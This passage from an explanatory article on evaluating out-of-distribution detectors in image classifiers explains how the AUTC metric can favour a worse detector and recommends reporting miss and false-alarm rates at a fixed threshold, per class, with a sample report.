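AUTC depends only on the difference between two averages, so a detector that makes more errors can get a better score. This happened in Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' own comparison of ODIN with SNGP, a network that replaces the usual output layer with an approximate Gaussian process. Both networks were trained on CIFAR-10, and the unknown images came from TinyImageNet.

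| | ODIN | SNGP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| Miss rate at 5% false alarms | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| AUTC (lower is better) | 33.6% | 26.4% |

SNGP has the better AUTC because it gives known images scores close to zero. But at the same false-alarm rate, it misses more than three times as many unknown images as ODIN does.

Rescaling the scores, for example by squaring them, also changes AUTC, even though the system could make exactly the same decisions with a squared threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also note that AUTC weights both kinds of error equally, and suggest reporting the two areas separately or weighting them by severity. They leave to future research whether a wide gap between scores makes detection more robust in use.

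Their other recommendation, which is more useful for judging reliability, is to also report both error rates at a fixed threshold. Researchers should choose the threshold on known data or on a separate set of unknown images, and use it for every OOD dataset. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, similarly separates results that need no threshold from decisions at a threshold. It also reports false alarms at the chosen threshold, how long detection takes, and how much scores drift when nothing has gone wrong.

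### What a report of the test should contain

Because FPR95 has two meanings, researchers should write "a 40% miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate" instead of "FPR95 = 40%". A useful report also includes:

- **The classes.** List the known and held-out classes, how the researchers chose them, and whether pretraining may have included the held-out ones.
- **The threshold.** State its value and which images determined it.
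- **Miss rates by class.** Give the rate and the number of images for every held-out class. An interval for new classes should treat classes as the sample and name the population they represent.
- **False-alarm rates by class.** With these, a user can estimate the overall rate for a different mix of known classes.
- **Everything left out.** State how many images the researchers excluded and why.
- **Errors on known classes.** Report how many accepted known images have the wrong label. Guérin and colleagues warn that good OOD results alone can give a false sense of safety.
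- **Precision in use.** Calculate the share of flags that would be right for one or more plausible shares of new inputs.

Excluding cases from a score can change it greatly. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) examines a benchmark for systems that locate objects in pictures. The benchmark computes AUROC and FPR95 only from objects that the system reports. In one combination of network and OOD dataset, the system reported nothing in 59% of the images, so the scores excluded any unknown objects in them. Suppose each of 100 images contained one unknown object, and the system reported one object in each of 41 images and flagged 40 of those objects as unknown. Its miss rate would appear to be 2.4%, although it had reported nothing in the other 59 images.

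For the invented network with four held-out classes, a short report might read: "With a threshold set on 999 separate images from known classes, the network wrongly flags 5.0% of 6,000 test images from those classes, ranging from 2% to 11% by class. It wrongly accepts 10%, 20%, 50% and 80% of the images from four randomly chosen held-out classes, with 1,000 images per class. Four classes are too few to estimate the miss rate for other new classes. If 0.1% of inputs come from new classes and the average rates hold, about 1.2% of flagged inputs will be from new classes."
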